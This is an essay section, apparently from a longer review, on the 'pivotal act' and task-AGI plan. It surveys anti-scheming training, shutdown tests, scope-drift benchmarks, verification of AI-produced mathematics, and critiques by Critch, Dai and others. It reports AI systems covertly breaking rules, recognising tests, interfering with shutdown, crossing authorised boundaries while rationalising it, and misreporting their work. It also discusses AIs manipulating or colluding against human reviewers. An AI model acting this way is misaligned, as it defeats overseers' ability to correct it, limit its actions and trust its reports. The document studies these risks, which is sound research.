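*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about a written set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

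A thirtyfold reduction is strong evidence that a restraint can carry over. But if each stage of a long project had an independent 0.4% chance of a covert action, the chance of at least one in 500 stages would be 87%. Human supervisors might catch most covert actions in ordinary work, but in a pivotal act a single one at the wrong moment could be disastrous.

The models' written reasoning also often showed that they knew they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests. This awareness also makes it harder to trust any staged test of whether a system would accept correction when it could resist.

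### Tests of shutdown

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews direct studies of the shutdown problem in language models. In older questionnaires, larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and more training on human feedback increased the preference for avoiding shutdown. In more recent tests, models were given tools and an unfinished task in a computer environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

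Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, built the best-known of these environments. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more ordinary explanation of the result than one based on Russell's coffee robot. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main job. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished.

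That is good evidence against the idea that this model had a strong drive to survive, but weaker evidence that the instructions were the whole cause. The model might recognise that staying on helps it finish its task, but give that benefit less weight than a clear order to stop. People need to know how much weight it gets as training rewards longer and harder projects.

The dispute matters for the plan because its operators could write "shutdown comes first" in their instructions, but they would rely on the system to apply that rule to conflicts they hadn't foreseen, such as an order to stop when half the nanomachines are already at work. The Palisade environment contains only one conflict, and people can rewrite the prompt after they see what went wrong. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which would allow much more variety.

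A few experiments try to make AI systems accept shutdown, rather than just measure whether they do. Agents with the goals constructed in *Corrigibility Transformation* accepted correction in small grid worlds, and so did language models whose prompts described such a goal. Following a goal described in a prompt is much easier than learning one through training and keeping it.

The results need to be described carefully. Researchers had the small Qwen model choose between continuing to run and stopping in invented situations. They point out that a choice to keep running doesn't show that the model has any aim of preserving itself. By the same reasoning, a choice to stop doesn't show that it lacks such an aim.

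### Staying within an authorised task

Of the behaviours developers now measure, staying within an authorised task most closely resembles the limits on a task AGI. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the boundary by the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long its access may last. Drift occurs when the agent crosses this boundary while pursuing its goal, without an attacker's instruction, as the enchanted broom in Soares's talk would.

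In ordinary software work, users seldom list everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which three of four widely used coding agents destroyed an old settings file that was outside their task. It also points out that if a test's instructions spell out the limits, the test measures whether the agent can match its actions to a list, not whether it can infer the limits itself.

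*ScopeBench* (2026) is a harder test, in which the agent can't succeed without breaking the rules. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent is supposed to confirm a security weakness for a client, but the proof lies behind a boundary the client has told it not to cross, so the right response is to stop and report failure. A task AGI would need the same willingness to fail, and training that rewards only finished work gives it no practice at stopping short.

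The UK government's AI Security Institute found more such failures in a stronger model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before OpenAI released it in September 2026. The model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Sometimes it continued after the instructions had stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs, it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

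OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Its reasoning is still troubling for the plan, because the model sometimes understood the limit correctly and then justified crossing it, which clearer instructions may not prevent.

OpenAI found related problems in the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and at the end of September 2026 it shelved the model's planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, misreported what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or telling users about its work.

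The same model had improved at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. This is the practical form of the problem mild optimisation was meant to solve. Pivotal acts make the balance harder, since a system that gives up easily won't stop every dangerous AI project.

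On several occasions in 2026, OpenAI's agents also left the scope of their training or tests and reached real outside systems. After one of these incidents, in September, the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would investigate why GPT-6.1 had become worse at staying in scope.

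### From today's systems to a pivotal act

Nearly every successful repair in these experiments came after researchers had seen the failure. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because the agent had run past it. Anthropic added tools to its safety training because Claude had misbehaved in tests with tools. Once people know what the training lacked, adding a small amount of it can be enough. But nobody has seen a system carry out a pivotal act, so the operators of such a system would have to guess what to add to its training.

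Their guesses might improve if researchers became good at predicting how training will carry over, but for now the results often surprise researchers. Jose and Stastny had sensible reasons to expect their documents to protect the model, but the documents made it worse. Kutasov and colleagues expected near copies of the test to work better than they did, and were surprised by how well conversations about other people's problems worked.

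Honesty learned in health conversations can reduce cheating in other fields, which counts against the most pessimistic view, that good behaviour never extends beyond the situation it was trained in. But Yudkowsky claimed that skill would carry over *further* than restraint, and none of these experiments measures how far each extends as a model grows more capable. Comparisons between successive models are mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at hard tasks but worse at keeping to its limits, while Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much better than the earlier Opus 4.

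The largest gap between these experiments and a pivotal act is in how powerful the model is. Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. Good behavior in these experiments, like a clean record on practice jobs, is therefore limited evidence of how a more powerful model would behave, but bad behavior is still informative. If a model correctly identifies a boundary and then crosses it to finish a security exercise, its developers have no good reason to trust it with a task that would change the world.

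## Whether people could check the plan before it runs

Operators who can't be sure that an AI's good behaviour will carry over to the pivotal act could still check its plan before letting it start. In his exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky described a genie that takes a short-term goal from people, draws up a cautious plan, and describes the plan and its probable consequences. It acts only after people have checked them. People then look at the results and make their next request. A genie asked to paint every car pink might ask whether toy cars count and warn that some of the paint would wash into rivers.

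According to Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, this exchange has to give the AI enough information to recognise a finished task and find an acceptable way to complete it. It also has to let the user confirm that the plan is acceptable. An AI could have a good plan and still fail the last requirement because its operators couldn't tell that the plan was good.

### Asking without steering

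The AI first has to choose which decisions to ask people about, since they can review only a small share of them. Christiano thought the workload could grow exponentially. To answer a question about a long project, people may have to consult other AIs, which then have questions of their own. If each question led to three more, the fifth round of follow-ups would contain 243.

Each question also gives the AI a chance to influence the answer. Yudkowsky argued in *User manipulation* that an AI has an incentive to influence people whenever its plans involve them, unless its designers specifically prevent this. For example, a genie that follows instructions is more likely to succeed at easy ones, so it has a reason to talk its users into giving it those.

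Explaining a plan creates a similar problem. If the designers reward the AI for explanations that the operators call clear, the AI will look for whatever words get that response, and a short, soothing account may do better than an accurate one. Arbital's open problems include getting an AI to explain things to programmers without optimising the programmers in this way. Even a hypothetical question carries this risk. If somebody asks how the AI would, in principle, paint cars pink, the AI might choose the answer most likely to get the programmers to paint things pink themselves.

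Yudkowsky raised the same worry about AIs that choose actions by predicting what people would approve. He expected such an AI to find proposals that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of harmful plans and the AI considers 1,000 harmful plans, about ten would pass. An AI that ranks plans by predicted approval may well pick one of those, even if it has no wish to deceive. The operators can therefore learn little about the plan it picks from the reviewers' error rate on ordinary plans.

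### Why Yudkowsky thinks no useful plan is checkable

Items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin* give reasons the check could fail even if the AI described its plan honestly. An AI that is better than people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't check all the possibilities themselves. Its output then takes effect in a world people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading the output whether the results will be good.

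Yudkowsky also argued that any pivotal act people can't already perform must rely on something the AI has worked out and they haven't, if only that a particular series of actions leads to the intended result. People could foresee all the effects of the AI's plan only if it were much weaker than they are in that field, and then they would hardly need it. He concluded that no AI could produce an output that people could first check and then safely use to save the world. He regarded such an output as another form of the weak pivotal act.

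His example is an air conditioner. If you showed the correct design to somebody in the thirteenth century, they still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

But people who don't know something before the AI explains it may still be able to follow the explanation. A patient teacher could show a thirteenth-century reader that gas cools as it expands, and the reader could test this with a small pump before building anything. lc thought he could have followed the AI models' security research if they had explained it. Yudkowsky's standard, foreseeing *all* the effects, is also stricter than the one people apply to each other's plans.

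His point about the outside world is harder to answer. An explanation covers only the effects the AI mentions, and even an honest AI may not know all of the plan's effects.

### Where checking is easier than finding

Christiano replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, checking an answer is much easier than finding one in nearly every field of research and development. For example, suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,633. If they divide by each prime number in turn, they succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes a single multiplication, whether or not they trust whoever supplied it.

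Checking is this easy because the question is exact and the answer contains everything needed to settle it. A design for a brain scanner has neither advantage. The operators could scan a mouse and see whether the copy behaves like the original, which would be good evidence about one of the scanner's purposes. They would also want to know that the scanner does nothing harmful, and no single successful trial can show that.

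Checking a plan may even be harder than finding one if the designer is hostile. Someone who writes a million lines of software can hide a flaw in one line, while the reviewer has to consider every line. Christiano's claim is most convincing when the people or AIs doing the work are trying to get it right, but the check on a pivotal-act plan also has to work if the AI isn't trying to.

### An oracle that outputs only proofs

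An AI's output is easiest to check in mathematics. An Arbital dialogue about how an untrusted AI could break out of its box describes a confined oracle that writes its proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple program can then check each proof and delete it without anyone reading it.

The oracle can't get a correct checker to accept a false theorem, whatever its goals. The most it can do through this channel is withhold a proof. But the operators have no theorem whose proof would amount to a pivotal act.

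In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thought people could plausibly save the world in that case with a "shallow" prover. It would learn a vast number of simple proof patterns by practising against itself, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

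*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 forum post, proposes a plan meant to work without the aliens. A mathematical AI would be used to make a lot of money, perhaps over $100 billion, in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for a private or multinational intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research. The AI would help by breaking common forms of encryption and finding unknown software flaws. The agency would then persuade developers to stop and support international bans.

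A commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that plenty of clever people were already working on the first. The author agreed, and thought the most likely way to fund the agency might be to find a very rich backer, which wouldn't require an AI. He also admitted that he had spent much less time on how to stop the research.

The proposal loses the oracle's main advantage. A checker can confirm that a method for breaking a cipher works, but not that the agency will use it well or that developers will listen.

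### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

Four years later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of advanced mathematics generated by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI included proofs for about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

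The manuscripts therefore let us compare results that have a formal checker with results that need human readers. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

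Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of them notable, and only one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

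These readers were experts and had no reason to suspect sabotage. If a hostile AI had written the manuscripts, it could have put its errors where readers were least likely to look.

### A valid proof of something slightly different

Even with a formal proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed how easily a mismatch can arise. They wrote a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded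 that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's most famous result, a solution announced in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. In one step, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (measures of how quickly a quantity changes), while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They did not claim that the written proof was wrong. They also proved that, in the worst case, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, though this doesn't show how often a careful translation of a particular paper will fail.

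Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians could therefore have good reason to believe the theorem before understanding why it is true. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper.

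In mathematics, people can confirm that an AI's answer is correct even if they couldn't have found it and can't follow it, which counts against the broadest reading of Yudkowsky's argument. But a proof checker confirms only that a statement follows from the axioms, and the operators of a pivotal act need to know what will happen in the world.

To get the same assurance about a brain scanner, someone would have to formally define an accurate copy of a person, list every unacceptable side effect, and supply a correct model of the physics and biology. If any of these contained a mistake, a valid proof would establish the wrong claim. People would therefore still face the problem of describing the task correctly, but in a stricter language.

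Checking an answer also gives people little information about the system that produced it. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents for the Navier–Stokes problem. They worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. This system looks very different from the shallow prover that Yudkowsky hoped would be safe to build. After checking the proofs, OpenAI published them for anybody to read, whereas Alice and Bob would have deleted them.

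### How well weaker judges can do

When no formal checker is available, the operators must rely on people or on AIs they trust more than the one they are judging. Human experts are slow and scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions written by leading experts in their fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By the end of October, the company was withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reported.

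AI reviewers are much faster. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the doubtful step in the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. In 3 minutes and 24 seconds, it found the difference between four and five derivatives and pointed to the lines responsible. A model that OpenAI had already released could find a discrepancy in the work of an unreleased system. However, the researchers had told it which step to examine and what kind of fault they suspected. Finding an unknown fault somewhere in a thousand pages is much harder, and one success doesn't show how often Astra would miss such a fault.

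Operators who use an AI reviewer also have to trust the reviewer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined one AI designing tiny machines and another checking the design, each secretly pursuing its own goal. If both were advanced enough to predict each other's reasoning, the designer could offer the checker half of everything it gained in exchange for approval. He didn't think AIs of about human intelligence could make such a deal, so his objection doesn't rule out using them as reviewers, but they would still have to judge a plan from a more capable system.

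## Who would carry out a pivotal act, and the case against planning one

Even if every technical part of the plan worked, someone would have to order the pivotal act. For a while, a small group would control a machine that could stop every other AI project in the world and presumably do much else. Some critics think this is reason enough to reject the plan, even if alignment were easy. Others think that merely preparing for a pivotal act makes the danger worse.

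### The temptation to misuse a task AGI

Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses "moral hazard" to mean the risk that an AGI's directors will give in to the temptation to use it in ways everyone else would call bad, such as declaring themselves God-Emperors. This temptation lasts as long as people use a task AGI, which is one reason Arbital gives for eventually moving on to a sovereign.

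The temptation could last a long time. In an online discussion, one participant imagined ordering the system to give its user the power to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, while disrupting the current world order as little as possible. The user would then hold that power for years and keep deciding which projects were unsafe.

Good intentions may not be enough either. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who began arguing against MIRI's strategy in 2004, worried that AIs could give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or present them with wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. The participant who had imagined the order expected competent, careful operators to avoid such problems. The reply was that careful operators make failure less likely, but the plan still depends just as much on their judgement.

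Appointing overseers may only pass the temptation on to people who are less trustworthy than the programmers. Arbital suggests giving both groups a real say. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of supporting a selfish order. If both have to agree, the risk falls to 1%. But if each group also has a 20% chance of blocking a good act, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The groups' decisions may not be independent, since both face the same temptation.

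### What a trustworthy project would need

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what an AGI project would need. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, and MIRI published it almost unedited after several failed attempts to revise it.

Most of the list matches the conditions in MIRI's 2017 strategy, such as closed research and a commitment to the common good, but the document is more specific. Both the people with legal control and those with practical control must be trustworthy, because a board of directors might own the project while an engineer with the right password could run the AGI. Security must stop an organisation such as Russian intelligence from stealing the code, or enough information to rebuild it within about a year.

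Some of these requirements conflict. Secrecy protects the AGI from thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the team's mistakes. Dai pointed out that researchers have found flaws in widely used cryptographic methods years after the publication of their security proofs, because the proofs made false assumptions, for example about what an attacker could do. Anyone in the field could check those proofs, but a small team working quickly and in secret would have far less help with a much less understood problem.

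People can also easily mistake general decency for the particular competence required. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation with somebody who thought Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was adequate to develop AGI. This alarmed the essay's author, who answered that Lightcone was not a high-reliability organisation.

A LessWrong reader noticed that Yudkowsky several times wished for a safeguard and then said that trying to get it would have bad consequences. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that pursuing a pivotal act would have bad consequences too.

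### Critch's case against intending to act alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch criticised the plan for one AI developer to use a safe AGI to shut down all other developers by force. It might hack into their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run media campaigns against them or threaten them. Critch had often heard people joke about this, and had met at least a dozen who meant it.

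He accepted their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first safe project does nothing about the others, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first project therefore has to attack the rest. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising systems. It can show them to neutral, influential people who hadn't believed such systems were possible, and those people can help bring in regulation.

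Critch argued that the harm starts long before anyone attacks:

1. The company has to hire people who are willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, or at least to tolerate one.
2. Other institutions sense the hostility and stop cooperating.
3. As the company grows, its employees no longer all know one another. A new employee who doubts the plan looks like a possible traitor, so trust inside the company falls too.
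4. People leave and take news of the plan with them. Rival developers fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they hurry to build AGI first and take more risks.
5. Once the company has a powerful system, its staff feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them or prepare a defence.

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the head of such a company should be nervous too, because an employee who would break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the boss.

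Critch wanted humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI had escaped onto the internet. But he objected to AGI developers being the ones who prepare to do it.

These are forecasts of how people would behave, and Critch gave no example of a company that had followed this course. The fourth step also happens only if the secret gets out. But a company that hid its intention would have to deceive its partners and many of its own staff, which is hard to reconcile with a credible commitment to the common good.

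### Whether acting together is realistic

John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would lead to effective regulation. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments haven't banned it, despite frightening results and plenty of ideas for regulation. Wentworth expected AI to be harder to ban, because its central dangers are less obvious and there is much more money in it.

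Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the effects of intending it. Wentworth granted the point but said it didn't settle the matter, because Critch had not compared the two strategies. He believed that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. That means a factor of at least 100, so if a lone project had a 10% chance, an attempt by many governments would have at most 0.1%. He gave no calculation, and the failure to ban one kind of virus research is weak evidence for so large a ratio.

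Another commenter asked what the team would do the day after it melted the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy and try to destroy it, then rebuild the chip factories. To prevent this, the team's AI would have to be able to defeat every army on Earth, and the team would then have to replace the governments or win them over. The commenter didn't see how that could be much easier than building a fully Friendly AI.

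Wentworth agreed that destroying existing GPUs wouldn't be pivotal unless something also kept people from making more. As rough illustrations, he suggested AI-driven propaganda, which might not provoke governments, or nanomachines that destroy GPUs and are extremely hard to eradicate. The commenter expected people to design chips that the nanomachines didn't recognise as GPUs. This exchange weakens the case for the plan more than Critch's points about morale do. A task AGI is supposed to be easier to build because its job is limited, but the job is barely limited if it includes holding off every government.

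### Spreading the change over many institutions

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of a change that no single actor imposes. His example was an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices while different governments installed them. The change would be gradual, and nobody would have reason to fear that a single laboratory was about to transform the world overnight. Critch thought this was safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act, though he didn't claim that humanity would succeed.

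This proposal prompted Yudkowsky's remark about vague plans sounding mild. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter suspected that such a pulse would require an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia and the system's owners were in the United States, the missile might start a war. A third commenter thought that any system able to recognise rogue AIs would be complicated enough for a superhuman AI to hack.

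Critch's process would still require force, but it changes who has agreed to the force and who has reason to panic. A government that helped to build the network would be less likely to treat it as an attack. Governments that refused would still have to be persuaded or coerced. In a conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments couldn't stop somebody else from building AGI within months or a couple of years, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

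Rob Bensinger, who had explained MIRI's 2017 strategy, distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall. He compared this to the FDA's restrictions on Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. He was happy for people to choose a process if it proved most likely to work, but he didn't want them to rule out single acts before comparing the options.

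### Whether the concept encourages heroics

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, would prefer people to stop using the term "pivotal act". He thinks it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Safety in complex systems mostly comes from other kinds of action. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by changing many parts and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't spread. A team of armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor properly, but nobody would design a safety programme around that. Kulveit also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

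Bensinger answered that a lack of precedents shows little, because AGI would itself be unprecedented. He expected AGI to destroy the world unless somebody deliberately prevented it, and he saw no path from 2022 to a good future without major events. He argued that even if a rule holds for most complex systems, you can't tell from the rule when you have met an exception.

Kulveit said he hadn't claimed that heroism never matters, only that most safety comes from other sources. He expected the market to create some pressure towards alignment, because better-aligned systems may also work better, but he didn't say this would be enough. Raemon, who had written the post they were discussing, still thought the concept of a pivotal act was useful for checking whether plans would end the acute risk period. Many plans sound helpful but may not end it even when combined.

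The power station is a good model for a single careful developer but a weaker one for the whole world, where the layers of defence would have to cover every developer, including those who don't want them. Kulveit could reply that a single act also has to reach everyone.

Part of this disagreement is about what "pivotal act" means. Critch wrote about single actors, but Arbital's definition concerns only the size and permanence of the effect, not who brings it about. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says that MIRI is still working on a pivotal act, in the form of an international ban on dangerous AI development. Still, Yudkowsky's own standard example was "burn all GPUs", so readers had reason to associate the term with one group using force.

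### Wei Dai and the dispute over MIRI's intentions

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai went back to MIRI's older plan, from about 2013, to build a sovereign. He argued that people could have seen it was a bad plan without knowing how hard alignment would be:

- MIRI was relying on its own new and disputed theory of what moral claims mean.
- A small team couldn't be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. A cautious team would therefore never have launched the AI, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did launch it would have been reckless.
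- Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most people would have refused to trust the group with this if they had known about it.
- The plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

In a comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, Dai said that the team might have included only one philosopher.

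Steven Byrnes took the other side, partly as devil's advocate. As he understood it, MIRI had never called the plan good, only better than the alternatives, so listing the plan's faults couldn't refute MIRI's position. He thought an international project would probably have the first four faults too. On the fifth, he distinguished trying to build a Friendly AI from warning people loudly about AI. The warnings may have hastened the race, but he doubted that Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, which had taken a very different technical approach.

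Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could work on the problem as adults. Byrnes pointed out that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe, so more of them might bring the same outcome sooner.

Habryka objected that Dai had misdescribed MIRI's plan. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. After talking to him, Dai changed "take over the world" to "world-altering". Other commenters cited older evidence, including a talk posted in 2011 in which Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that this somebody was his institute. One commenter believed that MIRI deliberately switched its plan from a sovereign AI to a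 limited AI for science and engineering around 2016, though he wasn't sure of the date.

MIRI's own plans for a task AGI are less clear. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, recalled people at MIRI discussing acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger. She couldn't say how much influence MIRI thought it would have over such an act, and MIRI kept most of its research confidential for several years. Habryka sees an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and publishing advice for whoever is going to build a powerful AI anyway. But Critch's argument applies to both, because rivals would be just as frightened of a company that had taken the advice.

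Dai thought most of his objections also applied to the task version, and added that nobody had found a good task. If an AI burned all the GPUs, he expected people to start building new ones the next day.

### States and the concentration of power

A private project might never get the chance to carry out a pivotal act. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argues that powerful militaries are unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, because it threatens national security. The operators would then work for a government, and other governments would have to guess what it intended.

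*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, by covert tampering if possible and by bombing the computers if necessary. A pivotal act would look like such an attempt. The AI's operators might sincerely plan to stop after one task, but a foreign government couldn't verify this and would be foolish to rely on it.

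The deterrent has its own weaknesses. Rivals would have trouble finding a project as secret as Yudkowsky wanted, so they might miss it or sabotage a harmless one. Sabotage between nuclear powers could also start the kind of war everyone was trying to avoid.

The danger can come from inside a country too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but that advanced AI could do their work. They worry especially about AIs that are loyal to a few leaders, AIs with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

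The pivotal-act plan relies on a corrigible AI, which obeys its operators, and a closed project, which keeps everybody else away from the AI. The designers could train the AI to refuse orders that would help somebody seize power, but it would then have to judge its operators' motives, and it might refuse the pivotal act. Wei Dai suspects that there may be no good solution. He suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the nature of AGI, or of the economy that follows it, may favour concentrated power.

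Yudkowsky and Soares now think it matters much less who is in charge. On the website for their 2025 book, they answer the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* by saying that an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from the people around it. Moral hazard is a problem only for people who can make an AGI do what they want, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to being able to do that.

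## Why MIRI stopped expecting the plan to work

MIRI lost hope in the task AGI gradually, between 2017 and 2024. People often sum up the change by saying that MIRI decided alignment was impossible, but its leaders never claimed this. Their statements from these years concern four different claims:

- *A safe task AGI is impossible in principle.* Yudkowsky has explicitly denied this.
- *Nobody can build one on the first critical try with present methods.* Yudkowsky argued this in *AGI Ruin*.
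- *Alignment researchers won't finish before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.* This was the main technical reason for MIRI's change of strategy.
- *A company that is building AGI anyway should aim for a pivotal act.* A MIRI employee still recommended this in late 2022.

Someone can consistently believe the last three, because the best available plan may still be a bad one.

### The research that was supposed to make the plan possible

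MIRI's 2017 strategy required developers to understand in detail how their system solves problems. MIRI (2017) didn't expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. It therefore wanted the field to start with a kind that people could understand. To help with this, MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff, mostly software engineers, over two years.

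Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that, in its new research, MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The alternative had to be about as widely applicable but produce systems that were much easier to understand and direct. It didn't have to be fast or cheap to run, and Soares said that MIRI's algorithms wouldn't be classifying images anytime soon.

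The immediate aim was what Soares called "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he thought about infinity incoherently, as did the best mathematicians in 1700. By twenty, he could think about it clearly because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts.

Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about what it means to aim an AI at a task. For example, he couldn't say exactly what it takes for a system's reasoning to be about the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo reasons about a board, not the whole world, which is one reason not to worry about it taking over, even on an implausibly large computer. The designers of a task AGI would need to know what makes the difference if they wanted it to think about brain scanners but not about its operators.

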